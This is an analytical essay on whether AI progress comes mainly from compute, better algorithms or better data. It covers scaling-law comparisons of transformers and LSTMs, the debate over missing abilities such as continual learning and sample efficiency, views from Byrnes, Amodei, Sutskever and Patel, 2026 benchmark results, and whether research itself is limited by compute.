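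Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million on the same web text, tuning the learning rate separately for each design. The transformer's error fell in proportion to C^(−0.093), and the LSTM's to C^(−0.067). With these exponents, the formula for f(C) gives a gain proportional to C^0.28, which nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute. On the fitted curves, the LSTM needs 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an error of 3.4 above the minimum, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. Restoring the four older components to the transformer changed its exponent only slightly, to −0.089. The post-2017 improvements they tested therefore saved a roughly constant proportion of compute.

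The other scale-dependent change was in how developers divide compute between parameters and data. In 2020 a group at OpenAI led by Jared Kaplan recommended spending most additional compute on larger models. With ten times the compute, a developer would use about five times the parameters and twice the data. In 2022 a group at DeepMind found that parameters and data should grow about equally, so the same increase in compute would mean roughly three times as much of each. The group used this recipe to train a model named Chinchilla. The two recipes perform similarly in runs of the size that Kaplan's group tested, but Chinchilla's advantage grows in larger runs. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain from published scaling laws. They note that nobody knows how many developers had followed Kaplan's recipe.

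They then extended their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the compute of a typical notable model in 2023:

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers that follow Kaplan's recipe | 352 | 72% |
| From Kaplan's recipe to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| All other changes they counted | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

The gains multiply (apart from rounding), so their logarithms add, and each change's share is its logarithm divided by the logarithm of the total. The two scale-dependent changes give 352 × 3.7, or about 1,300. The base-10 logarithms of 1,300 and 3,360 are 3.11 and 3.53, so these changes account for 88 percent of the total on a logarithmic scale. But 22,000 is still 6.5 times as large as 3,360. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better tokenizers, many small inventions or errors in their exponents could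 explain the difference.

The 2023 figure is an extrapolation to training runs tens of thousands of times larger than that of their largest transformer, which took roughly 2 × 10^17 FLOP by the rule of six operations per parameter per token. Their final experiments took three days on eight V100 chips. When they made the gap between the two exponents 25 percent smaller or larger and kept the measured result at 10^16 FLOP the same, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. Researchers have also spent much less effort finding the best settings for large LSTMs than for large transformers, and better LSTM settings might narrow the gap.

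Other studies give some support for a large gain at intermediate scales. Gundlach and colleagues' curves imply that the transformer was worth a factor of about 77 at 2017 compute levels. Josephson puts its gain at 10 to 50 in large runs, and Hernandez and Brown found a gain of 61 over an earlier translation system. Ho and colleagues' fit gave only about 7, but they modeled the transformer as reducing error by the same proportion at every scale, so their fit could not have shown much change in the gain with scale. Several older experiments found that changing the architecture hardly affected the scaling exponent, but a 2021 study of speech models found that transformers improve faster with compute than LSTMs do. The evidence that transformers scale better is fairly good, but the figure of 352 could easily be several times too high or too low.

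### The contribution of better data

Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same collection of text, so their experiments can't measure how much improvements in data have helped. Ho and colleagues can't separate the effect of better data from that of better algorithms, because both can reduce the number of tokens a model needs.

Beren Millidge, in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), argues that most of the measured algorithmic progress comes from better data. Developers used to train models on lightly filtered web pages. They now filter those pages heavily and add text written by other models, often chosen to suit the tasks they want a model to do well. They also spend heavily on data. Surge AI, a data supplier, reportedly had more than $1 billion in revenue.

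Anson Ho finds this argument most convincing for synthetic data and for distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the abilities of a language model called BERT and took 3 percent of the compute to train. The apparent gain of more than thirtyfold leaves out the compute used to train BERT, without which DistilBERT couldn't have existed. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reach a level of ability that another model has already reached, but it is less useful for improving the best models.

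In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel and Han tested the role of data with an experiment much like the one on SAT solvers. They chose a published model recipe and a public collection of text to represent each stage of progress from 2019 to 2025, then trained new models with combinations of the two. At 10^19 FLOP, switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data gave a gain of 12, while switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 one gave only 3.7. They measured performance on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice, because error in predicting text isn't comparable between models trained on different texts.

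This is good evidence that data contributed more than recipes at that scale. It doesn't conflict with Gundlach and colleagues' results, because GPT-2, the 2019 recipe, was already a transformer, so the most important scale-dependent change happened before the start of Patel and Han's comparison. The newest recipe and the newest data together gave a gain of 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years, which is well below Ho and colleagues' rate of nearly 3 times a year.

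The advantage of better data may shrink in larger models. Patel and Han point out that a small model can store little, so its developers have to choose its training text carefully, while a large model can learn from almost anything useful. Heavy filtering also leaves less text, so a large model would have to train on the same passages dozens of times. The measured advantage also depends on the test. Models trained on the Pile, a 2020 collection that includes scientific papers, legal opinions and computer code, did worse than those trained on the 2019 collection, probably because the tests covered ordinary English prose.

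Both of these data collections and the recipes concern pretraining, and algorithms may have mattered more since then. Millidge describes 2022 to 2024 as largely a period of scaling up, and sees more real changes in methods afterwards. His main example is reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. It began to work well on language models partly because algorithms improved, but it also needed pretrained models good enough to succeed sometimes, since a model that always fails never earns a reward. Better data and larger training runs had produced those models, so it's hard to credit any one input with the result.

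### Why progress doesn't divide into shares

Economists often measure technological progress as the growth in output that additional capital and labour can't explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that AI researchers usually measure algorithmic progress the same way. They assume capability equals A × T, where T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithm, and divide capability by T to find A. A tenfold better algorithm is then worth exactly as much as ten times the compute, and each input has a definite share of the progress.

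The paper contrasts this with a deliberately extreme alternative, in which capability equals min(A, T) × T. A better algorithm then helps only if there is enough compute to use it. Suppose the algorithm (A) and compute (T) both rise from 100 to 1,000, which raises capability a hundredfold. The better algorithm alone would have added nothing, and the extra compute alone would have raised capability tenfold. The division of credit therefore depends on which input is added first, and either order describes the history correctly. If compute is added first, each input gets credit for a factor of 10, but if the algorithm is added first, compute gets credit for the whole factor of 100.

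Ho and colleagues divided the credit using Shapley values, a standard method that averages each input's contribution over every possible order of adding the inputs. They concluded that 60 to 95 percent of the improvement in language models came from scaling and 5 to 40 percent from algorithms. In the example, the same method applied to logarithms gives compute three quarters of the credit. But a forecaster can't use that average to predict what would happen if compute stopped growing, because in the example progress would stop completely.

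In its surveys, AI Impacts has asked AI researchers a more useful question, which is how much less progress they would have expected over the past decade with only half as much of one input, such as half the fall in hardware prices or half the progress in algorithms. If capability were A × T, the losses from halving the logarithmic growth of each input in turn would add up to 50 percent. In the min(A, T) example they add up to 75 percent, 50 for compute and 25 for algorithms, because with less compute, part of the improvement in the algorithm also goes unused. The answers are only opinions, but researchers can give them without having to divide the credit between inputs.

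Some algorithmic work has value that doesn't appear in comparisons at equal compute. Patel and Han argue that much research on model design has made larger training runs possible. As models grow, training can become unstable, run out of memory or slow down drastically. A change that prevents this may save hardly any compute in a small model, but without it the large run would fail. Crediting the large run's results entirely to the additional chips would therefore be misleading.

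Scale dependence probably doesn't fully explain the rapid gains. Anson Ho notes that models improved considerably in a year when training compute grew little, and he thinks better data explains this more easily than scale dependence does. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls Gundlach and colleagues' evidence against the simple A × T model conclusive, which seems too strong for an extrapolation from such small models. Still, even moderate scale dependence would affect what the yearly figures mean.

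The same models can show fast algorithmic progress or none, depending on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers that use the same algorithm but more compute each year. These models are always about twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so they show no progress against that baseline. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs appears to grow by about 63 percent a year, so a developer using LSTMs as the baseline could report rapid algorithmic progress every year without inventing anything.

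The benefit of better algorithms also depends on how much compute a developer has. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that for a developer limited to 10^16 FLOP, algorithms improved only about 20-fold over roughly a decade. Chips that doubled in performance every two years would improve 32-fold in ten years. Only developers with enough compute for much larger training runs could get the bigger algorithmic gains. Forecasts that algorithmic efficiency will triple every year are based on a period when the compute used to train notable models was growing about fourfold a year. If that growth slowed, algorithmic progress might slow too, even if AI systems were doing the research.

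## What present algorithms may lack

Compute-equivalent gains compare algorithms only on tasks the older one could already do, so they can't show whether present algorithms would fail to acquire some abilities with any affordable amount of compute. Many researchers think human-level AI depends on such abilities. Their main candidates are learning from little data, learning on the job, predicting the physical world, and doing well at work that no program can grade. People who expect more compute to be enough mostly agree that models are weaker than humans at these things, but they think the weaknesses will shrink with further training or won't matter much.

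### Learning from little data

Sample efficiency is how much a learner gains from a given amount of data or experience. Language models have little of it; GPT-3 was trained on far more text than a person reads in a lifetime.

*Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026), from the news site Transformer, compares a teenager learning to drive with Waymo's self-driving cars. A Florida teenager needs 50 supervised hours at the wheel to qualify for a licence, or 1,500 miles at 30 miles an hour. Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles on real roads, over a hundred thousand times as far, and billions more in simulation. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because many of Waymo's miles came after its cars could already drive well, and because the teenager has also spent sixteen years watching things move.

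Some of the human advantage may come from evolution. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (2025) that evolution probably prepared people to see and move. He recalls that at five he could already recognise cars well enough to drive, though a small child has seen little of the world. But people also learn mathematics and programming quickly and reliably, and these are far too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. He concludes that people probably have a better general method of learning. He also allows that the explanation may lie partly in hardware, because neurons may do more computing than researchers think.

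A strict test of whether developers have closed this gap would be to train a system from scratch on no more than a child sees, hears and reads, and check whether it reaches adult ability. A looser test would allow any amount of prior training and measure only whether the finished model learns an unfamiliar skill as fast as a person does. The looser test matters more for a forecast, because developers pay for the initial training once and every copy benefits from it.

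### Learning on the job

Continual learning is the ability to learn from experience after training ends, and to retain what was learned without losing earlier skills. Deployed language models don't do this, because their parameters stay fixed after release. When a chatbot seems to remember a user, it is usually looking up notes in a separate database.

Patel has tried for years to build tools from language models for his own work. He says a model might do a seven-out-of-ten job of picking the best clips from a transcript, but he can't help it improve over several months as he could an employee, so he still hires people. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* he describes a dinner at which a biologist said part of her work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model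 to do that. Patel thinks this reply overlooks that each laboratory prepares its slides differently and that a job contains hundreds of such small tasks. People are valuable, he argues, because nobody has to build a training programme for each task.

The main technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting. A neural network spreads its knowledge across its parameters, so training it on something new alters the parameters that store old knowledge. Researchers noticed the problem in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* (2026) reports that it still affects large language models. The brain seems to avoid it by dividing the work between the hippocampus, which stores new memories quickly and keeps them fairly separate, and the neocortex, which changes slowly.

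Developers have several ways around the problem. They can mix old examples into the new training data. They can also freeze the model and train a small set of extra parameters on top of it. This technique, called low-rank adaptation, works for adjustments but not for large new skills. A third option is to put the new information into the context window, the text a model can take into account at once. Several models now have windows of one to two million tokens.

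Google researchers have tried changing the architecture. Their Titans design, from December 2024, adds a small memory network that updates its own parameters when it encounters something surprising, while the main model stays frozen. In *Nested Learning*, from November 2025, they made layers update at different speeds, so that some adapt at once and others preserve older knowledge. A model built this way, HOPE, did better than standard transformers on several tests. But it had at most 1.3 billion parameters, and the tests didn't measure whether it could learn new skills in realistic settings. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that the method probably just makes a model "forget a little bit less". Ali Behrouz, the paper's lead author, doubted that it would be enough.

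Liu would consider continual learning solved when a system could gather its own training data from new experiences, work out what problem it faced, and absorb the lesson without overwriting old ones. Forecasts vary widely. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Patel expected companies to release something that year that they would call continual learning, but thought reaching the human level might take another five to ten years. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, still called the problem unsolved in *How to Build the Future* (2026).

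### Predicting the physical world

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks AI needs a better world model, an internal model of how things behave that lets an agent predict the results of its actions. Before leaving Meta, he said nobody would reach human-level AI just by scaling language models.

LeCun's alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. A language model predicts the next token, and a video generator predicts pixels. A JEPA system compresses what it observes into a more abstract description and predicts only that. In a video of a car on a tree-lined road, for example, it could track the car's position and speed without predicting the movement of every leaf. LeCun wants to combine this with a system that acts and learns from the consequences, so that an agent can try several actions in its internal model before choosing one. His new company,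 AMI Labs, is working on this.

A robot using V-JEPA 2, one of Meta's models, has moved objects it had never seen before on command. This is encouraging, but planning inside such a model still works only for fairly short and specific tasks. A convincing success would be a robot that could do the chores in an unfamiliar house about as well as a new human helper after an hour or two of practice.

Patel argues that algorithms, rather than hardware, hold robots back. People with very little training can do useful work by operating existing robots remotely, so the hardware must be good enough. Companies send people into a thousand homes to record how to pick up dishes and fold laundry because they don't have an algorithm that could learn these tasks the way a person would.

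A system could do nearly all cognitive work without being able to fold laundry, so poor robots don't rule out human-level AI. LeCun's supporters think the gap affects cognitive work too, because a manager who wants to enter a new market, for example, has to break that goal into steps and predict the effects of each. They suspect language models are unreliable in long tasks because the models represent cause and effect poorly. The robot experiments don't test this idea, and language models have been getting better at long tasks without JEPA.

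### Work that no program can mark

Reinforcement learning works only where there is some way to recognise a successful attempt. A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem or run tests on code, but it can't determine whether a novel is good or a research project was worth starting.

Sutskever thinks models don't generalize well enough from one kind of task to another. He compares them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best. Another student practises for only 100 hours and also does well, and most people would expect this student to have the better career. Sutskever thinks models are an even more extreme case of the first student, because developers collect every competition problem they can find, generate variations, and train on all of them. He also thinks developers take ideas for training tasks from the tests they want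 their models to do well on. That would help explain why a model can score highly on a hard programming test but, when a user reports a bug, replace it with a second bug and later bring back the first.

The usual training method scores only the finished attempt, so a model may take thousands of steps on a problem before it gets any signal, and every step then gets the same score. A value function would give the model a running estimate of how well it is doing, much as a chess player knows at once that losing a piece was bad. Sutskever suspects that emotions partly serve this purpose in people. He describes a man who lost his emotions after brain damage and could still solve puzzles, but took hours to choose his socks. But he expects value functions mainly to save compute, and he regards poor generalization as the more fundamental problem.

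To close the gap, developers would have to show that training on tasks with checkable answers improves performance about as much on tasks without them. Showing this would be slow because the evidence has to come from expert judgment or from how projects eventually turn out.

Sutskever calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He thinks the field is now returning to research, but with big computers, and doubts that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. He says he has ideas about how people generalize so well but can't discuss them freely, so outsiders can't judge them. His company depends on investors believing there is something better to find.

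Patel draws a similar conclusion from how developers spend their money. They buy practice environments in which AI systems learn to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. People don't need to rehearse every program they might use. Patel argues that this training is pointless if AI systems will soon learn on the job, and that human-level AI isn't close if they won't.

Some reply that teaching a skill once is more efficient than having every copy learn it separately. Patel agrees for skills such as using a browser or other common tools, but thinks most jobs depend heavily on company-specific skills. Others reply that developers only need to build an automated AI researcher, which will then discover how AI can learn from experience. Patel finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that people have worked on for most of a century.

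A company that expected models to learn on the job in two years would still want to sell one trained to use Excel now. He overlooks this motive when he argues that either the training is pointless or human-level AI is distant. The spending on such training is good evidence that models can't yet learn on the job, but weak evidence about how long it will be before they can.

### Byrnes's brain in a box

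Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, goes much further than Patel or Sutskever. He expects someone to discover a different kind of algorithm that learns as the brain does and makes most of today's hardware unnecessary. His demanding standard for AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly human-level AI) is that a system should be able to write a business plan, found the company and build it up to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. He believes language models will never do this, whatever developers add to them, but he doesn't argue for that belief in the essay.

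Byrnes's main evidence that another algorithm exists is the human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. It has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells. Byrnes regards it as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts out random. The instructions for building the whole brain have to fit into a small genome, and evolution had little time to change them after humans and chimpanzees split. Yet people used the same unmodified design to invent farming, science and rockets. Neuroscientists have dozens of incompatible theories of how the cortex works. A correct and complete theory would let programmers build a simulation that could do everything the cortex does, and nobody has come close. Byrnes concludes that the world contains at least one powerful learning algorithm that no one has discovered.

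Byrnes guesses that a single gaming graphics card could both train this algorithm and run it at human speed. He estimates that training would take at most a thousandth of the compute used for the language models of 2022, which on the estimate for GPT-4 means at most 2 × 10^22 FLOP. A brain that used this much in thirty years would average 2 × 10^13 FLOP per second, which is within Carlsmith's main range but a fiftieth of his central figure. Byrnes expects researchers to use about ten H100s, which would finish training in 23 days at their rated speed, close to the couple of weeks he has in mind.

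Byrnes's third and most unusual prediction is that once the new approach does anything that looks like a step towards AGI, it will need only 0 to 30 person-years of further work to reach superintelligence, meaning a system that works things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. In *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario based on language models, the same progress takes millions of person-years of research. Byrnes thinks the transition could take two years at most and might happen within a single training run.

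He gives two reasons. His first reason is that a brain-like system would have to start from nothing, so most of the difficulty would come before anyone took it seriously. Language models become useful early because they imitate human writing, but he expects this to stop working near the limit of what people already know. He compares a brain-like system to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games by playing itself. Making AlphaZero as good as a skilled human took a lot of work, but making it much better took little more. His second reason is that once researchers understood the brain in outline, they could draw on some 100,000 neuroscience papers for the details.

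The obvious objection is that somebody would have found such an algorithm already, since companies have spent billions of dollars on AI and people rarely overlook such a valuable improvement for years. Byrnes admits this but gives exceptions, including wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and a new shape of baseball bat. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that nobody has proved despite a $1 million prize, even though the proof may turn out to be elegant. His strongest answer is again the cortex, which researchers still don't understand after decades of work and billions of dollars.

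The suitcase and the bat are poor comparisons, because hardly anyone was doing research on them. Byrnes notes that deep learning was a backwater as late as 2012, but neural networks had lacked the computing power and data they needed, so they don't show that people can overlook an algorithm that existing machines could run. The cortex does answer the general objection, because its algorithm certainly exists and nobody has found it. But this doesn't show that the algorithm is simple or that a gaming card could run it. Those claims depend on uncertain estimates of what the brain computes.

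Other critics say that language models will reach superintelligence first. Byrnes disagrees and expects events to settle the matter soon. Some think a new approach would be just another variety of machine learning, and he replies that varieties can differ enormously. The different scaling curves of LSTMs and transformers support him, although the full gain from switching to transformers took years of growing compute to appear. A fourth group expects AI systems to discover the new algorithm themselves. Byrnes thinks they will help only as other research tools have, and adds that his concern is what happens after the discovery, whoever makes it.

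The claim about 0 to 30 person-years is the weakest part of his case. In a comment on *Foom & Doom 1*, a reader points out that an algorithm with a simple core can still take a long time to develop. A 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, yet researchers needed many years to develop it. The reader also expects an inefficient version of the new algorithm to come first, perhaps combined with a language model or trained partly by imitation.

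Byrnes's own numbers make this likely. If the finished algorithm needs 2 × 10^22 FLOP, a version a thousand times less efficient would need 2 × 10^25, about as much as GPT-4, and several companies could pay for that today. They could run a useful but inefficient system on a large cluster well before anyone could run one on a gaming card. Byrnes expects the new approach to attract little money until it can do things that language models can't, which might keep it off large clusters for a while. But if results from small experiments improved steadily with compute, a company would have good reason to try a bigger one.

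The AlphaZero comparison is also inconclusive. The same reader estimates that going from skilled human play to strongly superhuman play at Go takes 30 to 300 times more compute. That wouldn't delay Byrnes's system much, since even 300 times 2 × 10^22 FLOP is less than was used to train GPT-4. However, chess and Go programs took many years to pass through the range of human ability, and they were already useful and well known during that time.

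Byrnes expects the new approach to arrive in 5 to 25 years, though he admits that nobody knows. If he is right, there is already a huge hardware overhang, and the supply of chips is almost no help in predicting when the approach will arrive.

### Amodei's "Big Blob of Compute"

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, holds nearly the opposite view. He told Patel, in *We are near the end of the exponential* (2026), that he still believes the "Big Blob of Compute" hypothesis, which he wrote down in 2017, two years before Sutton's essay. The hypothesis is that clever new techniques matter little and only about seven things matter a lot. The first five are the amount of compute, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, and an objective that keeps producing improvement as training grows. The last two concern the numerical stability of the network, so that a very large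 training run doesn't break down.

Amodei's hypothesis gives algorithms a larger role than its name suggests. Someone has to invent the objective and the methods that keep training stable, and choosing good data takes skill. Amodei claims that these inventions already exist. He counts both text prediction and reinforcement learning as objectives that can scale.

Amodei thinks reinforcement learning is repeating the history of pretraining. OpenAI trained GPT-1 on a narrow collection of fiction, and it did poorly on other kinds of text. GPT-2 was trained on a wide range of web pages and could do things nobody had taught it. For example, given a list of house sizes and prices, it could continue the pattern, a crude form of linear regression. Developers began reinforcement learning with mathematics contests, then moved on to programming and now to many other tasks, and he expects broader practice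 to bring broader ability again. He therefore answers Patel's complaint about practice environments by saying that they aren't meant to cover Excel or Slack in particular, just as pretraining wasn't meant to cover every possible sentence.

He says performance on a wide variety of these tasks rises in proportion to the logarithm of training time. That makes progress predictable, but each tenfold increase in training time brings only the same improvement as the last. Patel cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord, based on OpenAI's published charts, that reinforcement learning compute would have to grow about a millionfold to give a boost comparable to one GPT generation. Ord had only scattered data, and developers can improve the method as well as scale it. Still, the logarithmic trend doesn't show that anyone can afford enough training to reach human level.

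Amodei accepts that language models' poor sample efficiency compared with people is a real puzzle, but guesses that it doesn't matter. A model starts with random parameters, without the preparation evolution gives people, so he places pretraining somewhere between evolution and a person's learning. He places learning from the context window between a person's long-term and short-term learning. If he is right, comparing trillions of training tokens with one childhood overstates the model's inefficiency, because pretraining also has to supply some of what people get from evolution.

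This can explain only part of the difference. Ten trillion tokens of text take up around 40 terabytes, about fifty thousand times as much as the human genome, so evolution can't have passed on anything like the contents of a training set. It must mostly have supplied a compact starting arrangement and a good way of learning, which is what Byrnes and Sutskever think is missing. Mathematics and programming also weaken Amodei's comparison, for the reason Sutskever gives. But even if Amodei is wrong about the source of the difference, he could still be right that it won't matter if developers can supply enough data for the work they care about.

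He makes a similar argument about learning on the job. He thinks the broad knowledge from training, plus what a model can learn within its context window, may be enough for what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center". A new programmer might need six months to understand a company's code, but a model can read the code into its context and start work. Engineers at Anthropic rarely complain that the model lacks experience of the company. Patel answers that programming is unusual because the code is a written record of most of what a newcomer has to learn. A video editor learns an employer's taste from months of conversation and correction, much of which is never written down.

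A longer context window would help if someone recorded those months. At four words a second, a million words take about nine working days to read, and six months of full-time reading covers about 14 million. A model would need a window roughly ten times longer than those now common. Amodei says longer windows raise engineering problems, such as storing the model's working memory on the chips. Patel notes that users already see models get worse as the context fills up. Amodei thinks this can happen when developers train a model on short contexts and then offer it with long ones.

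Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, agrees that scaling existing systems will eventually produce something indistinguishable from human continual learning. Amodei is less certain, saying that there may be gaps but also a good chance of solving continual learning directly within a year or two. He gives a 90 percent chance of his "country of geniuses" within ten years, and his hunch, at roughly even odds, is that it will take one to three. His main technical doubt concerns work that is hard to verify, such as planning a Mars mission, writing a novel or making a discovery like the gene-editing tool CRISPR. He says models already apply a good deal of what they learn from checkable tasks to other work, but he gives Patel no measurements of how much, and like Sutskever he runs a company whose value depends on his being right.

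### What researchers expect

Demis Hassabis told Lex Fridman, in *Transcript for Demis Hassabis* (2025), that it was "kind of 50/50" whether AGI needed new ideas or could be reached by scaling existing methods, and that DeepMind put about half its resources into each. In an interview with Big Technology, which CMSWire also carried, he leaned towards needing one or two more big innovations, and listed continual learning, better memory, more efficient context windows and long-term planning. But when Harry Stebbings asked him in 2026 about the biggest bottlenecks, he named compute, which DeepMind needs for testing new ideas as well as for scaling.

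Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in March 2026 that he would bet there is another architecture as big an improvement over the transformer as the transformer was over the LSTM. In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, presents this as an admission that scaling has failed. Marcus reads too much into the remark, because Altman could believe that a better architecture exists and also that the present one would reach human-level AI with more compute.

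The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society, surveyed a larger sample of 475 people, mostly researchers, for its report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025). According to TechSpot, 76 percent thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 67 percent of respondents were academics, and that the panel behind the report saw weaknesses in long-term planning, continual learning, memory for particular events and causal reasoning.

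The survey shows that many specialists believe something is missing, but not how much they think is missing. A respondent who expected one modest improvement to memory and another who expected a complete replacement for neural networks could both have answered "very unlikely". The meaning of "current approaches" also changes quickly. The blog post *AGI, ASI, A*I* (2026) points out that some researchers felt something more was needed around the release of GPT-4, and that reasoning models and the use of software tools have arrived since. Someone who said in 2023 that GPT-4's methods weren't enough may have been right, even if today's methods are enough.

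### The test scores of 2026

The survey came out in March 2025, and models have since become much better at two tests that seemed to expose their limits. One is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small, unfamiliar games without instructions. The player must find out by experiment how each game works and what counts as winning. In *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported that people could solve all the games. The paper's April revision listed the best model's score as 0.50 percent. By July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.16 percent, according to the foundation's *Claude Opus 5*.

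*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which the foundation published in September, gives two scores for the model, each using a different harness, the software that connects the model to the game. With the standard harness, which the foundation uses to compare developers, the model scored 62.7 percent. With a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the context window, it scored 99.9 percent. The model was the same in both cases, so the gain came from better handling of the context. This supports Amodei's view that a model can do a lot of its learning in context, at least for something as short as a game.

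The other test is Epoch AI's FrontierMath, a collection of original mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. When Epoch launched Tier 4, the hardest part, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of its 50 problems. Epoch later corrected the collection, leaving 43 problems in that tier. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on the corrected version and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that its scores no longer separate the best models.

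Within about a year, AI systems improved enough at unfamiliar games and research-level mathematics to show that their earlier failures did not mark a permanent limit. But these results don't show that scaling alone was enough, because the scores don't separate the effects of compute, new algorithms, better data and practice on similar problems. If OpenAI made an important algorithmic change, the same scores could be evidence that one was needed.

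ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath leave most of the proposed gaps untested. ARC-AGI-3 measures how quickly a model learns after an enormous amount of training, so it tests sample efficiency in the looser sense, not the strict one. It doesn't require the model to keep a new skill for months. Every FrontierMath problem is chosen for the model and has an answer that a program can check. Neither test involves physical objects.

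People have read too much into high scores before. Patel says that if he had seen Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain it could automate half of all knowledge work. He defines AGI strictly, as the ability to completely automate 95 percent of knowledge-work jobs. He thinks each new success has shown that these jobs involve more than he had realised.

As a more direct test, Patel asked Amodei to predict the year when Patel would have no preference between a human video editor who had worked for him for six months and an AI that had done the same. Amodei guessed one to three years, or between 2027 and 2029. Patel himself forecasts human-level continual learning in the 2030s.

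## Whether finding better algorithms itself takes more computing power

Even if human-level AI requires an algorithm nobody has found, the amount of compute available may still determine when somebody finds it. Researchers usually can't tell from a written proposal whether an idea will improve a model, so they have to train models and compare them, which takes chips. Hanson complained in 1998 that Moravec's model ignored how discovery depends on people and machines together. This matters more now that AI systems do some of the researchers' work. If research mostly takes thought, a company with plenty of AI systems doing research could improve its algorithms very quickly on the chips it already has, but the supply of chips would still limit progress if research mostly takes experiments.

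### From an idea to a known improvement

Researchers usually first test an idea for a better algorithm using little computing power. They train one small model with the change and one without it, then compare their errors. If the change helps, they repeat the comparison at several larger sizes to see whether the gain persists. The developer then tests the best changes together, because their gains often overlap, and finally uses the combination in a full-scale run, which is the only way to know for certain that it works at that scale.

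There are few later trials, but each uses a lot of compute. In an invented example, a developer tries 1,000 ideas using a ten-thousandth of the final run's compute for each, retests the best 100 at a hundredth each, and retests the best ten at a tenth each. The first round takes a tenth as much compute as the final run, and each later round takes as much as the final run, so about 95 percent of the experimental compute goes to the later rounds. A developer who could predict from the small trials which ideas would work at full scale would save nearly all of the experimental compute.

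*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an Epoch AI estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90 percent of its research and development compute for experiments and 10 percent for final training runs. Experiments include any training that didn't directly shape a public product, such as abandoned runs. Other researchers found similar proportions at Chinese companies. Epoch also concluded that experiments took most of OpenAI's total compute, so serving users took less than about 45 percent.

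Small trials can mislead when an improvement depends on scale. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM nearly doubled with each tenfold increase in compute, so it would have looked unimportant in a small enough trial. Researchers might abandon an idea that helps only in large runs because it failed a small trial.

### How far thought can replace experiments

Economists describe how inputs combine with a production function. A common one is

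Y = [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r)

K is research compute and L is research labour, whether human or AI. Y is the combined research effort, which for now can stand for the pace of progress. The weight a, between 0 and 1, reflects the importance of compute, and r describes how easily one input can replace the other. At r = 1, compute and labour replace each other at a constant rate. When r is far below zero, research needs them in nearly fixed proportions, so extra labour without extra compute is almost useless.

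Suppose K and L both start at 1 and a is 0.5, and then labour rises 100-fold while compute stays the same. If r = −1, effort rises to 1/(0.5 + 0.005), or about 2. If r = 0.5, it rises to (0.5 + 5)², or about 30. As r approaches 0, the formula approaches K^a × L^(1−a), which gives 10.

| r | Elasticity of substitution | Effort with 100 times the labour | Effort with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
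| −1 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 6 | 32 |
| Approaching 0 | 1 | 10 | No limit |
| 0.5 | 2 | 30 | No limit |

The elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − r), measures how much a company changes its ratio of compute to labour when their relative price changes by 1 percent. Economists call inputs complements if the elasticity is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1. If compute and labour are complements, a fixed amount of compute caps research effort, however many researchers there are and however fast they think.

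Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate this elasticity from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages during those years, and the companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on it, as one would expect if they were using compute in place of researchers. The estimated elasticity was 2.58, which makes compute and researchers strong substitutes.

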